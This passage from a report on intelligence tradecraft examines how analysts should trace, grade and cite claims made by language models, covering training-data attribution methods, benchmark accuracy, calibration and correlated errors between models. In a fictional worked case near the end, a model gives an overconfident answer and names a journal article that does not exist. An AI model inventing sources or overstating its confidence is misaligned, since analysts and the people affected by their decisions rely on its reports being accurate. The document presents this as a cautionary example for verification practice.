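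TrackStar found more supporting passages as the models grew and trained for longer, so it might do better on current models. It is also weak on very common facts, perhaps because the model learns them early and their gradients are tiny by the end of training. The extra training step measures how training on a passage once more would change the finished model, so it can't show what effect the passage had when the model first trained on it months earlier.

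### How far to trust the estimates

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tested. They blame errors in approximating H and uncertainty about whether the models had converged during fine-tuning. Their most basic objection is that a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour. If that is right, a better approximation of H won't be enough. Grosse and colleagues also acknowledge that influence functions in neural networks are a poor match for the question that motivated them, which is what would happen if the training data were different.

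Matlin and colleagues describe a practical failure of influence scores, which researchers used to find the documents that made a small model produce toxic text. Removing the top 10 per cent of documents reduced toxicity by 10 per cent at most. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33 per cent but noticeably damaged the model's general abilities. Results improved greatly when the researchers looked at individual tokens instead, because the document scores had mixed toxic passages with stray words in harmless text. A document may likewise score highly because of a sentence that has nothing to do with the compound.

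A method called DABGO works in the opposite direction. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, train one copy of a model to make its answer more likely and another to make it less likely. They then calculate the penalty on every training passage under both copies and rank the passages by the difference, largest first. The theory is that if learning the answer changes how well the model predicts a passage, learning the passage probably affected the answer.

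Berdoz and colleagues tested small models similar to GPT-2. On a model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, one extra training step on the ten passages DABGO ranked highest changed the probability of a generated sentence by 77.7 per cent on average, compared with 57.0 per cent for BM25's top ten. TrackStar's passages changed it by 8.9 per cent, about the same as random passages, though they ran TrackStar without one of its usual corrections. BM25 did better than DABGO when they used only the top passage.

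Berdoz and colleagues also retrained their model from scratch without the top passages, which is impossible for a large model. For four generated sentences, removing DABGO's passages raised the penalty more than removing those chosen by the other methods. Retraining gives much better evidence of cause than an estimate does, but this test covered only four sentences and a model trained on only 2 million tokens of literature. DABGO also has to run the whole training set through both copies for each new answer, which would take an enormous amount of computation with trillions of tokens.

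The methods seldom agree, though an analyst might feel more confident if several of them agreed on the gazette. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods on models with up to 8 billion weights, testing whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Between methods based on gradients and methods based on shared words, the predictions were right no more than 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models had learned the documents during fine-tuning, so the results may differ for documents learned in the first stage of training.

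Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. An honest analyst under time pressure could do the same without noticing. An agency that uses attribution should therefore choose its method before anyone sees the results.

### Matching the exact words

Searching for the answer's wording takes far less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer from one of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models with all of the model's public training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens for OLMo-2-32B.

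The tool first finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence. This search is fast because the developers sorted the training text alphabetically from every starting point, so looking up a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. The tool keeps the stretches with the least common combinations of words, roughly one for every 20 tokens of the answer. For each stretch, it retrieves up to ten documents, chosen at random if more than ten match. Finally, it merges overlapping results and uses BM25 to rank the documents by their similarity to the question and answer together.

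In the developers' test, answers averaged 458 tokens, and tracing an answer took 4.46 seconds. The tool runs on a single server with ordinary processors and 40 terabytes of storage.

In one example, OLMo's output included the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The tool highlighted the phrase and showed training documents that contained it, usually with the address of the original web page. An analyst who found such a page for the compound would know its publisher, and possibly its author and date.

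Even so, Liu and colleagues warn that users shouldn't treat the documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence or citations for it. A match shows only that the words appeared in the training data. The phrase "is a logistics headquarters" could match a hundred pages about other buildings. A match for "The walled compound on the river road is a logistics headquarters" would be much more informative, because that exact sentence is unlikely to have arisen twice by chance. But if fifty websites had copied it, the tool would show ten at random and might leave out the original. The model could also have learned the fact from a differently worded article.

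Matches also often fall outside the important part of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports a test of the tool on moral judgments by OLMo-2-32B. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86 per cent were in the model's reasoning, 12 per cent in its explanation, and only about 1 per cent in the decision itself. We should expect few matches in the decision, since it is presumably short. For the compound, the important part is also short, at two words, and a user could easily be impressed by matches in the sentences around it.

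Small changes in wording cause the opposite error. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool did better than a rival method on fragments of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable, but on fragments longer than 15 tokens it scored about 30 to 45 percentage points lower on a measure of how highly it ranked the true source. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many documents shared. Place names with several spellings in the Latin alphabet could break up matches in the same way, so finding no match for the compound wouldn't show that the training data never mentioned it.

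### Learning to recognise the source

Word searches work badly when an answer is short or paraphrased. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (*DataDignity*, 2026) trained a program to find the source in such cases. To be certain of the correct source for each answer, they had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that don't exist. They then trained nine open models further on these articles, so the models could have learned the facts only from them.

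The researchers also added decoys, which kept an article's subject, style and much of its wording but changed or deleted the facts needed to answer the test questions. Real archives are full of similar documents, such as a page that gives the compound's address and history but not its function. A search that matches only on subject will rank such a page highly.

The program converts an answer and a document into lists of numbers and compares them. In training, it learned to score the true source higher than unrelated articles, similar articles and decoys. The researchers tested it on answers whose source articles weren't in its own training data. They counted a result as correct if the true source, or a paraphrase of it, was among the top ten. The table compares the program with whichever of eleven existing search methods did best for each model and type of question.

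| Type of question | Best existing search | Trained program |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Many words replaced | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Framed as role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 52.2% |

The improvement is large, especially since the program had to beat whichever search worked best in each case. But even on plain questions, it missed the source nearly a quarter of the time. It also did poorly on indirect questions, such as those that require several steps of reasoning. Analysts often ask questions of this kind, such as "Where would a strike do most damage to the northern army's supplies?"

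The test was also easier than real tracing in some ways, because the program searched a few thousand invented articles instead of 3 billion documents, and each answer had a source in the collection. A real claim may have no source in the collection. The program would still rank ten documents for a claim the model had made up, and Li and colleagues leave a reliable confidence score to future work. They also caution that a high rank is evidence of support and not "a definitive causal claim", so an analyst should treat the ten documents as leads.

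### Models that identify their own documents

Developers could instead build tracing into the model from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens. It passes its calculations through a layer of more than 33,000 labelled concepts, so a user can see which concepts contributed to an answer and strengthen or suppress them. Its average test results were within about 10 per cent of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing.

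Madsen and colleagues claim that the model can also trace an answer to its training data. Seeing that the concept "military supply" contributed to the answer about the compound could help a developer correct a mistake. But the analyst needs to know which document mentioned the compound, and Madsen and colleagues describe the step from concepts to documents as retrieving "similar training data". As in any other search, a similar document isn't necessarily the source of the answer.

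In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa and colleagues propose teaching a model to name its sources. They give every training document a unique identifier. After the first stage of training, they train the model on examples in which it answers a question and adds the identifier of the document behind the answer. Writing such examples for every document would be impractical, so they write them for only some. They then test whether the model can name the right identifier for the remaining documents. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) similarly aims to attribute a model's knowledge without retrieval.

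The identifier is also a prediction, but it has some advantages over an ordinary reference from memory. Software can reject an identifier that isn't on the list, and the developer can open the document at once. If the identifiers are arbitrary numbers, the model also can't infer them from the subject, as it might infer the name of a gazette. A model that reliably gives document 48213 for the compound must have learned some connection between the two.

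That connection doesn't show that the document produced the answer. The model might have learned the compound's function from fifty news articles and the number 48213 from a gazette entry about the same site. The identifier would then be the training-data equivalent of a post-rationalised citation. Developers could test for this on a small scale by retraining the model without document 48213 and checking whether the answer changes. A high score for naming documents that contain the right fact would show that the documents support the answers, but not that they produced them.

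Developers could also train a model to quote its training text word for word. A tool like OLMoTrace could then confirm that the quotation exists and show the page it came from. A long quotation would be more convenient for the analyst than a paraphrase because it is easy to find and hard to produce by chance. But the model might still produce a quotation that fits an answer it had reached in another way.

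### Who can run a trace

An analyst who uses a commercial chatbot can't run any of these methods.

| Method | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Influence estimation | The training data, the model's weights and a great deal of computing |
| Text matching | The training data and an index of it, but not the weights |
| Trained search program | The candidate documents, examples with known sources and, in some versions, the model's internal activity |
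| Document identifiers | Control over how the developer trains the model |

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested whether outsiders could estimate influence with a substitute model when the original's weights were secret. A substitute with the same general architecture worked fairly well, even at a different size. One with a different architecture failed, even after training on the original model's outputs. The researchers assumed in all of these tests that the outsider had the full training data, and they note that attribution largely fails without it.

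They also found that untrained models could give informative influence scores. Using untrained models would save a lot of computing, but the finding raises a doubt about what the scores measure. An untrained model hasn't learned anything from the gazette, so its scores can only reflect similarities between the texts. Some of a trained model's scores may reflect the same thing.

Text matching is the most realistic option for an agency. It needs no access to the weights, which developers guard closely. The search could run on a server with 40 terabytes of storage inside a classified network, so the agency wouldn't have to send the developer a question that could reveal which compound it is interested in. The developer would still have to hand over an index that contains its training text, and may refuse for commercial or legal reasons. The agency could instead ask the developer to run the search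 on a batch of answers that hides the real one among many others.

An analyst could also give the same question to an OLMo model and trace its answer. The trace would not show how the commercial model produced its answer, because the two models were trained on different collections of text. It might still find a page about the compound, but the analyst would then be using the tool as a search engine for old web text.

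### What a trace would add to the source descriptor

If a trace led to the gazette, the analyst could fill in most of the fields that a claim from memory leaves empty. They could name the publisher, date the entry and say whether the writer was in a position to know. They could also consider the government's motives for publishing it and grade the gazette on its own record. They would know not to count the gazette and the model's answer as two independent sources.

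The descriptor's wording should depend on the method used to trace the claim. After a text match, the analyst can write that the model's training data includes a gazette entry with the same statement. After an influence estimate, they can add that the entry probably contributed to the answer, and name the method. Writing "The claim comes from the gazette" would require evidence from retraining, which nobody will have for a commercial model.

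The most useful search of the training data might be for the compound's name alone, without the words "logistics headquarters" from the model's answer. The results could include both the gazette entry and a later newspaper report that a school has moved in. A trace of the answer would tend to miss that report because the report contradicts it.

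## Measured accuracy, stated confidence and agreement between models

An analyst who can't trace the claim about the walled compound must still fill in the source field, and might enter the model's test score, its stated confidence, or the fact that a second model gave the same answer. None of these shows where the claim came from, though they are easy to obtain and may help the reader judge whether it is true.

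### Right answers, wrong answers and refusals

A reliability letter for a model would depend on how often its answers are right. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models 1,000 questions with short answers, such as an Algerian artist's date of birth, without web search. The table shows five of the models. Its figures for wrong answers are what remains after subtracting right answers and refusals.

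| Model | Right | Wrong | No definite answer | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 32.7% | 63.7% | 3.6% | 33.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | 42.8% |

GPT-5 gave more than twice as many right answers as Claude Opus 4, but also more than twice as many wrong ones, because it attempted nearly every question. The last column shows how often each model was right when it answered, which is the figure an analyst needs when they already have an answer. The two models are almost equal on this measure, at a little more than half.

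In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked models 6,000 harder questions from law, health, business and other professional fields, and told them that admitting ignorance was better than answering wrongly. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39 per cent. The researchers also report a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. GPT-5's was 81 per cent, so it answered about 49 per cent of all the questions wrongly.

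Models have improved a good deal since then. The highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking of September 2026 was 67 per cent. A revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), gives each model a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 per cent right and had a net score of 46, so it got about 22 per cent wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent, so it got about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong. Excluding refusals and partly right answers, about 93 per cent of Gemini's answers were right, compared with about 76 per cent of Claude's.

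A low hallucination rate can be misleading by itself. The lowest in the September ranking, 1 per cent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably refused almost everything. If a model answers only 20 of 1,000 questions and gets 8 of those 20 wrong, its hallucination rate is below 1 per cent, but 40 per cent of its answers are false.

### Why a general score cannot support a letter

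Claude Fable 5.1's score of 76 per cent depends heavily on the choice of questions. It is therefore not enough to earn the model a B, even though the captains in Samet's study expected a B source to be right 73 per cent of the time on average. Haas and colleagues removed questions that all the leading models could answer. Artificial Analysis did something similar for version 1.1, and most models' scores fell although the models had not changed.

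The questions also cover the wrong subjects. None of the six fields in AA-Omniscience is military, all the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. A test of recall in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses only questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, so that the model has probably seen the answers in training. This makes sense for measuring recall, but an obscure compound may have no Wikipedia page.

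Even within AA-Omniscience, the best model depended on the field. In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. Jackson and colleagues found that some models with high scores for overall intelligence did badly on factual reliability. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 led Artificial Analysis's ranking of general ability when it came out, but had a hallucination rate of 50 per cent because it tended to answer even when uncertain.

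Accuracy on questions of the same kind is much better evidence. For the compound, an agency could test the model on obscure buildings in the same region whose functions it knows from inspections or captured documents. Some should be buildings that the public has hardly written about, because these are more like the compound than any buildings a commercial tester could use. The agency should run the test on its own network, because the list of buildings would reveal what it knows.

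The list must include schools, farms and clinics as well as headquarters, because a model that called every walled compound a headquarters would get a perfect score on a list of headquarters alone. The wording of the questions matters too. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts in its test but often failed to recall them, especially when the fact was rare or the question reversed the usual order. A model might correctly identify the compound on the river road when asked what it is, yet fail when asked where the army's logistics headquarters is. The agency should therefore ask questions in both directions and word them as its analysts would.

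An accuracy test also needs enough questions. If a model gets 40 out of 100 right, the margin of error is about plus or minus 10 percentage points, which could easily change the reliability letter. Jackson and colleagues published 600 of their questions, an average of 100 per field, and warn that this is too few for reliable results in any one field.

The letter would apply only to the version tested. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, that model refuses factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

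With such a test, an agency could reasonably write that 40 of this model version's 100 answers about obscure buildings in the region were correct. The reader would learn how much to trust the model on that subject.

### What calibration measures

A test gives one figure for a whole group of answers, but the analyst cares about a single answer. Suppose the analyst asks the model for its confidence that the compound is a logistics headquarters, and it gives 85 per cent. That number is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 85 per cent of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 85 per cent confidence are true.

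Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting answers into groups, or bins, with similar stated confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and the other two terms are the bin's share of right answers and its average stated confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It states 90 per cent confidence in 60 of them and gets 42 of those right, or 70 per cent. It states 60 per cent confidence in the other 40 and gets 22 right, or 55 per cent. The error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14, or 14 percentage points.

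A model can score zero on this measure even when its stated confidence doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this happens if a model always states the same confidence and that number equals its overall accuracy. Suppose a model always states 80 per cent confidence, and correctly answers 72 of 80 questions about government institutions and 8 of 20 about military buildings. Its overall accuracy is 80 per cent, so its calibration looks perfect, but it was right on only 40 per cent of the questions about military buildings.

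An agency that wants to use stated confidence therefore needs to check it, like accuracy, on the same kind of question. It should also check whether the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

Recent models are often overconfident. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of about 24 percentage points for the confidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro stated when checking scientific claims. Combining the model's internal probabilities with a measure of its reasoning's consistency reduced the error to about 13 points, but an analyst using an ordinary chatbot usually can't see those probabilities.

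ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 frontier models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could know the answer to. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A wrong answer at 90 per cent confidence adds 0.81 to the total before averaging, while one at 50 per cent adds only 0.25. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than a baseline that guessed at random with suitably low confidence. The questions were about spatial reasoning, exact calculation and looking up words, so the ranking may not hold for facts about buildings.

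A model may also be nearly as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a baseline model's confidence averaged 93 per cent for right answers and 84 per cent for wrong ones. If the model reports 85 per cent for the compound, that figure doesn't help the analyst much in judging whether the answer is right.

Training can reduce overconfidence. In the same paper, when the model stated at least 70 per cent confidence, it was right 24 per cent of the time before special training and 78 per cent afterwards. Some overconfidence remained in the middle of the scale, where the model stated between 50 and 70 per cent confidence but answered 38 per cent of questions correctly.

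One explanation is that the model predicts its statements of confidence as it does any other text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn how people express confidence, not how often people are right when they express it. The paper favours a different kind of model. Training results suggest that the problem is at least partly fixable, but the paper also cites evidence that a model's self-assessment gets worse when the questions differ from those it learned on, which is a reason for caution about military sites.

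Researchers can estimate a model's confidence without asking it for a number by comparing how probable it finds a claim in a true context and in a false one. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) found that this improved calibration. However, neither this method nor the alternatives could separate true claims from false ones well in languages with little text online. If the only public writing about the compound is in such a language, the model's confidence is probably least useful for the claims the analyst most needs help judging.

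### Likelihood and confidence in Directive 203

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence figure wouldn't describe a claim's source. Suppose a model is 85 per cent confident in its claims about two compounds, one of which it learned about from a government gazette and the other from a magazine run by the government's enemies. The claims may be equally likely to be true, but a reader who knew the sources might ask how old the gazette entry is and whether the magazine had a reason to invent a military target, which can't be worked out from the confidence figure.

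People make the same distinction with human informants. "I'm almost certain" describes the informant's confidence, while "I delivered food there on Tuesday" gives a reason to believe them. An analyst would want the second statement in the report even if the first came from someone who was usually right.

In Directive 203, ODNI requires analysts to explain separately how likely something is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. They express likelihood using a fixed set of terms, such as "likely" for 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" for 80 to 95 per cent. Their confidence may depend on the amount and quality of the source material, the logic of the argument and their own understanding of the topic. To avoid confusion, they mustn't put a confidence level such as "high confidence" in the same sentence as a likelihood.

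The model's 85 per cent is closer to a likelihood and would correspond to "very likely", but the analyst should not just copy it. If a test on similar buildings showed that the model was right half the time when it stated about 85 per cent, "roughly even chance" would be a better description. In either case, the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgment would be low, because the only basis is an answer from memory with no supporting document.

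Turning "85 per cent confident" into "high confidence" would be a serious mistake, because an officer would take it to mean that the agency had good sources and had thought carefully about them. ODNI also wants analysts to explain what causes the uncertainty and what might change it. The judgment about the compound is uncertain because the source is missing, and a new photograph could change that judgment considerably.

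### What a second model adds

The analyst might next ask another company's model about the compound. If its answer is also "logistics headquarters", that agreement may not justify a credibility grade of 1 in the Admiralty system. That grade is for information that independent sources confirm, and both models' answers may come from the same web pages.

Suppose we give a model 1,000 true claims and 1,000 false ones, and it asserts 90 per cent of the true claims (900) and 10 per cent of the false ones (100). A claim it asserts then has a 90 per cent chance of being true.

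If a second model with the same rates is given those 1,000 asserted claims, and its errors are independent of the first model's, it asserts 90 per cent of the 900 true claims and 10 per cent of the 100 false ones. That leaves 810 true claims and 10 false ones, so the probability that a claim asserted by both models is true rises to 810/820, or 98.8 per cent.

Suppose instead that the second model tends to make the same mistakes as the first, and asserts 60 per cent of the first model's false claims and 95 per cent of its true ones. Both models then assert 855 true claims and 60 false ones, so the probability that a claim they share is true is only 855/915, or 93.4 per cent. The second model is as accurate as before over the whole set of claims, but its agreement is less informative because it shares more of the first model's errors.

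These calculations assume equal numbers of true and false claims. The shared mistakes matter much more if only 5 per cent of walled compounds in the region are logistics headquarters, as the last column of the table assumes.

| Evidence | Starting at 50% | Starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One model asserts the claim | 90.0% | 32.1% |
| Two models with independent errors assert it | 98.8% | 81.0% |
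| Two models with shared errors assert it | 93.4% | 42.9% |

If the initial probability was low, an analyst who wrongly assumed the models' errors were independent would think the compound was very probably a headquarters when, given the shared errors, it was probably something else. The rates are invented, but an agency could estimate real ones by giving both models its test on obscure buildings and counting how often they made the same false claim.

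### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. On questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have given 33 per cent. On questions from Hugging Face, most of which had more options, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

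This 60 per cent covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it differs from the 60 per cent in the calculation. If the second model were also wrong on 70 per cent of the questions that the first got wrong, and chose the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases, it would repeat 42 per cent of the first model's mistakes.

Models from the same company had more errors in common, so using different suppliers helps a little. But the more accurate models were, the more their errors matched, even when different companies had built them. Product names may also not reveal a connection between models. A Google model and a Writer model chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

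Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models that had to judge which of two responses was better. They converted the correlation between errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The researchers prompted each of five open models in two ways and counted the results as ten judges. Their errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91 to 93 per cent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

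Combining these frontier models with weaker open ones gave more independent evidence, because the two groups tended to fail on different examples, but it didn't always make the majority vote more accurate. The researchers also warn that the equivalent number doesn't predict a vote's accuracy. Their models judged text they were given, so the correlation could be higher or lower when models recall facts.

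Two papers provide some evidence on tasks closer to the analyst's. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates, and 30 estimates from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models about features of 300 writing systems, many of them presumably obscure. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of 3,000 items, or nearly 6 per cent. An analyst who treated unanimous answers as confirmed would have accepted all 172 errors.

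A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

Agreement between models still has some value. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) found that combining models from different families improved reliability, especially when the system had learned from examples which patterns of agreement to trust. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) also reports that consensus helps on reasoning problems, and shows that it helps more when the models' errors are less alike. But the paper finds that the benefit is limited by the share of questions on which all the models give the same wrong answer, since counting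 votes can't reveal those errors.

The analyst can't show that the two models learned about the compound from different documents, so their agreement doesn't justify a rating of 1. It is safer to count them as one source. If the same gazette entry or planted story was in both models' training data, a third company's model may only repeat the claim.

Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement. At least one of the 15 models gave the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions about Colombian law, so the answers that lost the vote were often worth reading. If two models call the compound a headquarters and a third calls it a school, the analyst should look for evidence of a school instead of recording a two-to-one vote.

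### Asking the same model again

The analyst could also ask the first model the same question twenty times. Chatbots usually choose each word with some randomness, so the answers may differ. If the model answers "logistics headquarters", then "barracks", then "customs depot", it is probably guessing. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday.

If an analyst asks a model the same question twenty times and gets the same answer each time, the answer is stable. It may still be false, because every answer comes from the same weights and the model will keep repeating a false claim it learned well. Suppose training on an old gazette entry has given the answer "headquarters" a probability of 95 per cent. The analyst should expect about nineteen of the twenty answers to be "headquarters", whether the army is still there or left years ago.

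*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites research showing that a model's repeated answers to a question can agree strongly and still be wrong. On hard questions, choosing the most common answer can be less accurate than asking once. Some agreement on a wrong answer is expected even if the model is guessing, because one answer will usually be more common than the others. In the open models the paper tested, this effect explained essentially all of the agreement on wrong answers.

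A model's track record could still include how often its answers are right when repeated runs agree. If an agency's test showed that answers about obscure buildings were right 60 per cent of the time when all twenty runs agreed and 20 per cent of the time when they didn't, the analyst could use the 60 per cent figure for a unanimous answer. That figure would already take the repetition into account. Counting the twenty answers as twenty confirmations would be a mistake, because they all come from the same source.

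## Writing the source description: a worked case

A model's test score or its agreement with another model can help an analyst judge whether the claim about the walled compound is true, but the report still needs a source description. The analyst can cite the model as a source, record it as a tool, or treat its answer as a lead and cite only the documents they find by following it.

Intelligence agencies are still working out which of these to do. CIA analysts are experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite what AI tools produce, according to remarks by Michael Ellis, the agency's deputy director, in The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence staff asks how anyone could verify that a model's work meets Directive 203 when the model may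 make up its sources. The staff points out that nobody would trust a human analyst who made up sources.

### Three ways to record a model's answer

ODNI's Standard 206-01 cites the model as a source. Its example, which Babel Street quotes, names a platform and gives the prompt. The Naval Postgraduate School, which educates US military officers, has a similar format for notes, with "Text generated by" followed by the software, company and full date.

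This works best when the model's words are the subject. If an analyst is studying what a popular chatbot tells people about a disputed border, the chatbot's answer is the original source, and an endnote that leads to a saved copy of it gives the reader what they need. For the compound, the same kind of endnote leads only to a repetition of the claim.

Recording the model as a tool means describing it as part of the method. The US Department of the Interior (2026) asks for "an appropriate level of citation" on official content that generative AI produced or significantly influenced. Recording the model this way works when it translates ten cables, because the analyst can cite the cables as sources and mention the model in a note on method. If the analyst did the same for the compound, there would be a note on method but nothing to enter in the source field.

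A general notice that AI helped to write a report is even less useful. SC Media's *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft* describes a generated assessment that looks complete, with confidence levels and a clear conclusion, but readers can't tell which source supports each sentence.

The third practice is to use the answer only as a lead. For factual claims, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Citation and Writing Guidance for Generative AI Use in Academic Work* tells authors to verify a model's output in credible sources and cite those sources instead of the model. The guide also includes the other two practices, since authors who quote a model's text must cite the tool, and those who use a model as part of their research method must describe how, including the prompts if necessary. The right practice therefore depends on what the author did with the model.

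That seems right for the compound, but an analyst who leaves the model out of the record may still be influenced by its answer. After reading "logistics headquarters", they might see a loading bay in a blurred photograph where they would otherwise have seen a garage. So the record should show that a model's answer prompted the search, and ODNI's optional appended reference can include this.

If the analyst has to issue the report before finishing the search, they should cite the model as the source for now, with a descriptor that makes it obvious that the document is missing.

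### A misleading descriptor and an honest one

On 1 September 2026 the analyst asks Larkspur 3.1, a fictional commercial model, "What is the walled compound on the river road used for?" The analyst supplies no documents and has web search switched off. The model answers that the compound is a logistics headquarters and, when pressed, puts its confidence at 85 per cent. When asked for a source, it names "Supply Structures of the Northern Command", the colonel's article in a 2019 issue of a defence journal.

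A hurried analyst might write this:

> A widely used AI research platform with extensive coverage of the region's armed forces identifies the compound as a logistics headquarters, citing a 2019 journal article by an army colonel. The platform has high confidence in this identification.

The analyst could defend nearly every phrase, but the reader would imagine a military database with an expert's article behind it. "Identifies" suggests that someone examined the site. The training data may include "extensive coverage" that never mentions the compound. "Citing" implies that the article exists, which the analyst hasn't checked. "High confidence" is the worst because it presents the model's 85 per cent as the agency's confidence.

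The analyst then spends twenty minutes on the reference. The journal is real, but none of its 2019 issues contains the article. The descriptor can now state what the analyst knows:

> Larkspur 3.1, a commercial language model, gave this answer from memory on 1 September 2026. The prompt was "What is the walled compound on the river road used for?" We supplied no documents and had web search off. We cannot trace the origin of the claim. The developer gives June 2025 as the end of the training data, but the information may be much older. In our test, this version correctly answered 40 of 100 questions about little-known buildings in the region. The model named a 2019 journal article as its source, but we checked every 2019 issue of the journal and did not find it. The conversation is saved as file 1187.

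If the agency had no such test, the analyst should write "We do not know how accurate this model is on such questions" rather than substitute a public benchmark score. If nobody had time to look for the article, the analyst should write that nobody had checked it. The descriptor omits the article's title and the colonel's name on purpose, because another analyst might copy them into a new report. Anyone who needs them can open the saved conversation.

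The Naval Postgraduate School's guide compares a model's output to a personal communication because readers often can't access either. A saved conversation gives readers access to the output, but they can't learn from it where the model's claims came from, whereas they could call a human correspondent and ask.

Analysts should save the conversation even when ODNI's rule on records doesn't apply. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies effectively put their decisions beyond oversight when they fail to record their dealings with AI. An investigator who wanted to know why a compound was on a target list would need the prompt as well as the answer.

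### The grade and the source summary statement

The Admiralty grade depends on which practice the analyst follows, even though the model's sentence is the same each time.

| Practice | What the source field names | Grade before the search |
|---|---|---|
| Cite the model as a source | Larkspur 3.1 | D6 |
| Record the model as a tool | An unknown source, with the model in a note on method | F6 |
| Treat the answer as a lead | Nothing yet | None |

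The D rates the model and comes from the agency's test, while the F rates the unknown origin of the claim. The number is 6 in both cases because the analyst has not yet compared the claim with anything independent.

A reader who saw D6 in one file and F6 in another could easily think two agencies had different evidence. The analyst should therefore write beside the letter what it rates.

The source summary statement covers the whole report, including the judgment about supplies to the northern front:

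> The judgment that a strike on the compound would delay supplies to the northern front depends on one answer from a language model. We have no document, image or human report that supports the answer, and the only reference the model gave failed our check. No specialist in this army's supply system has reviewed the judgment. A recent photograph of the site could change it.

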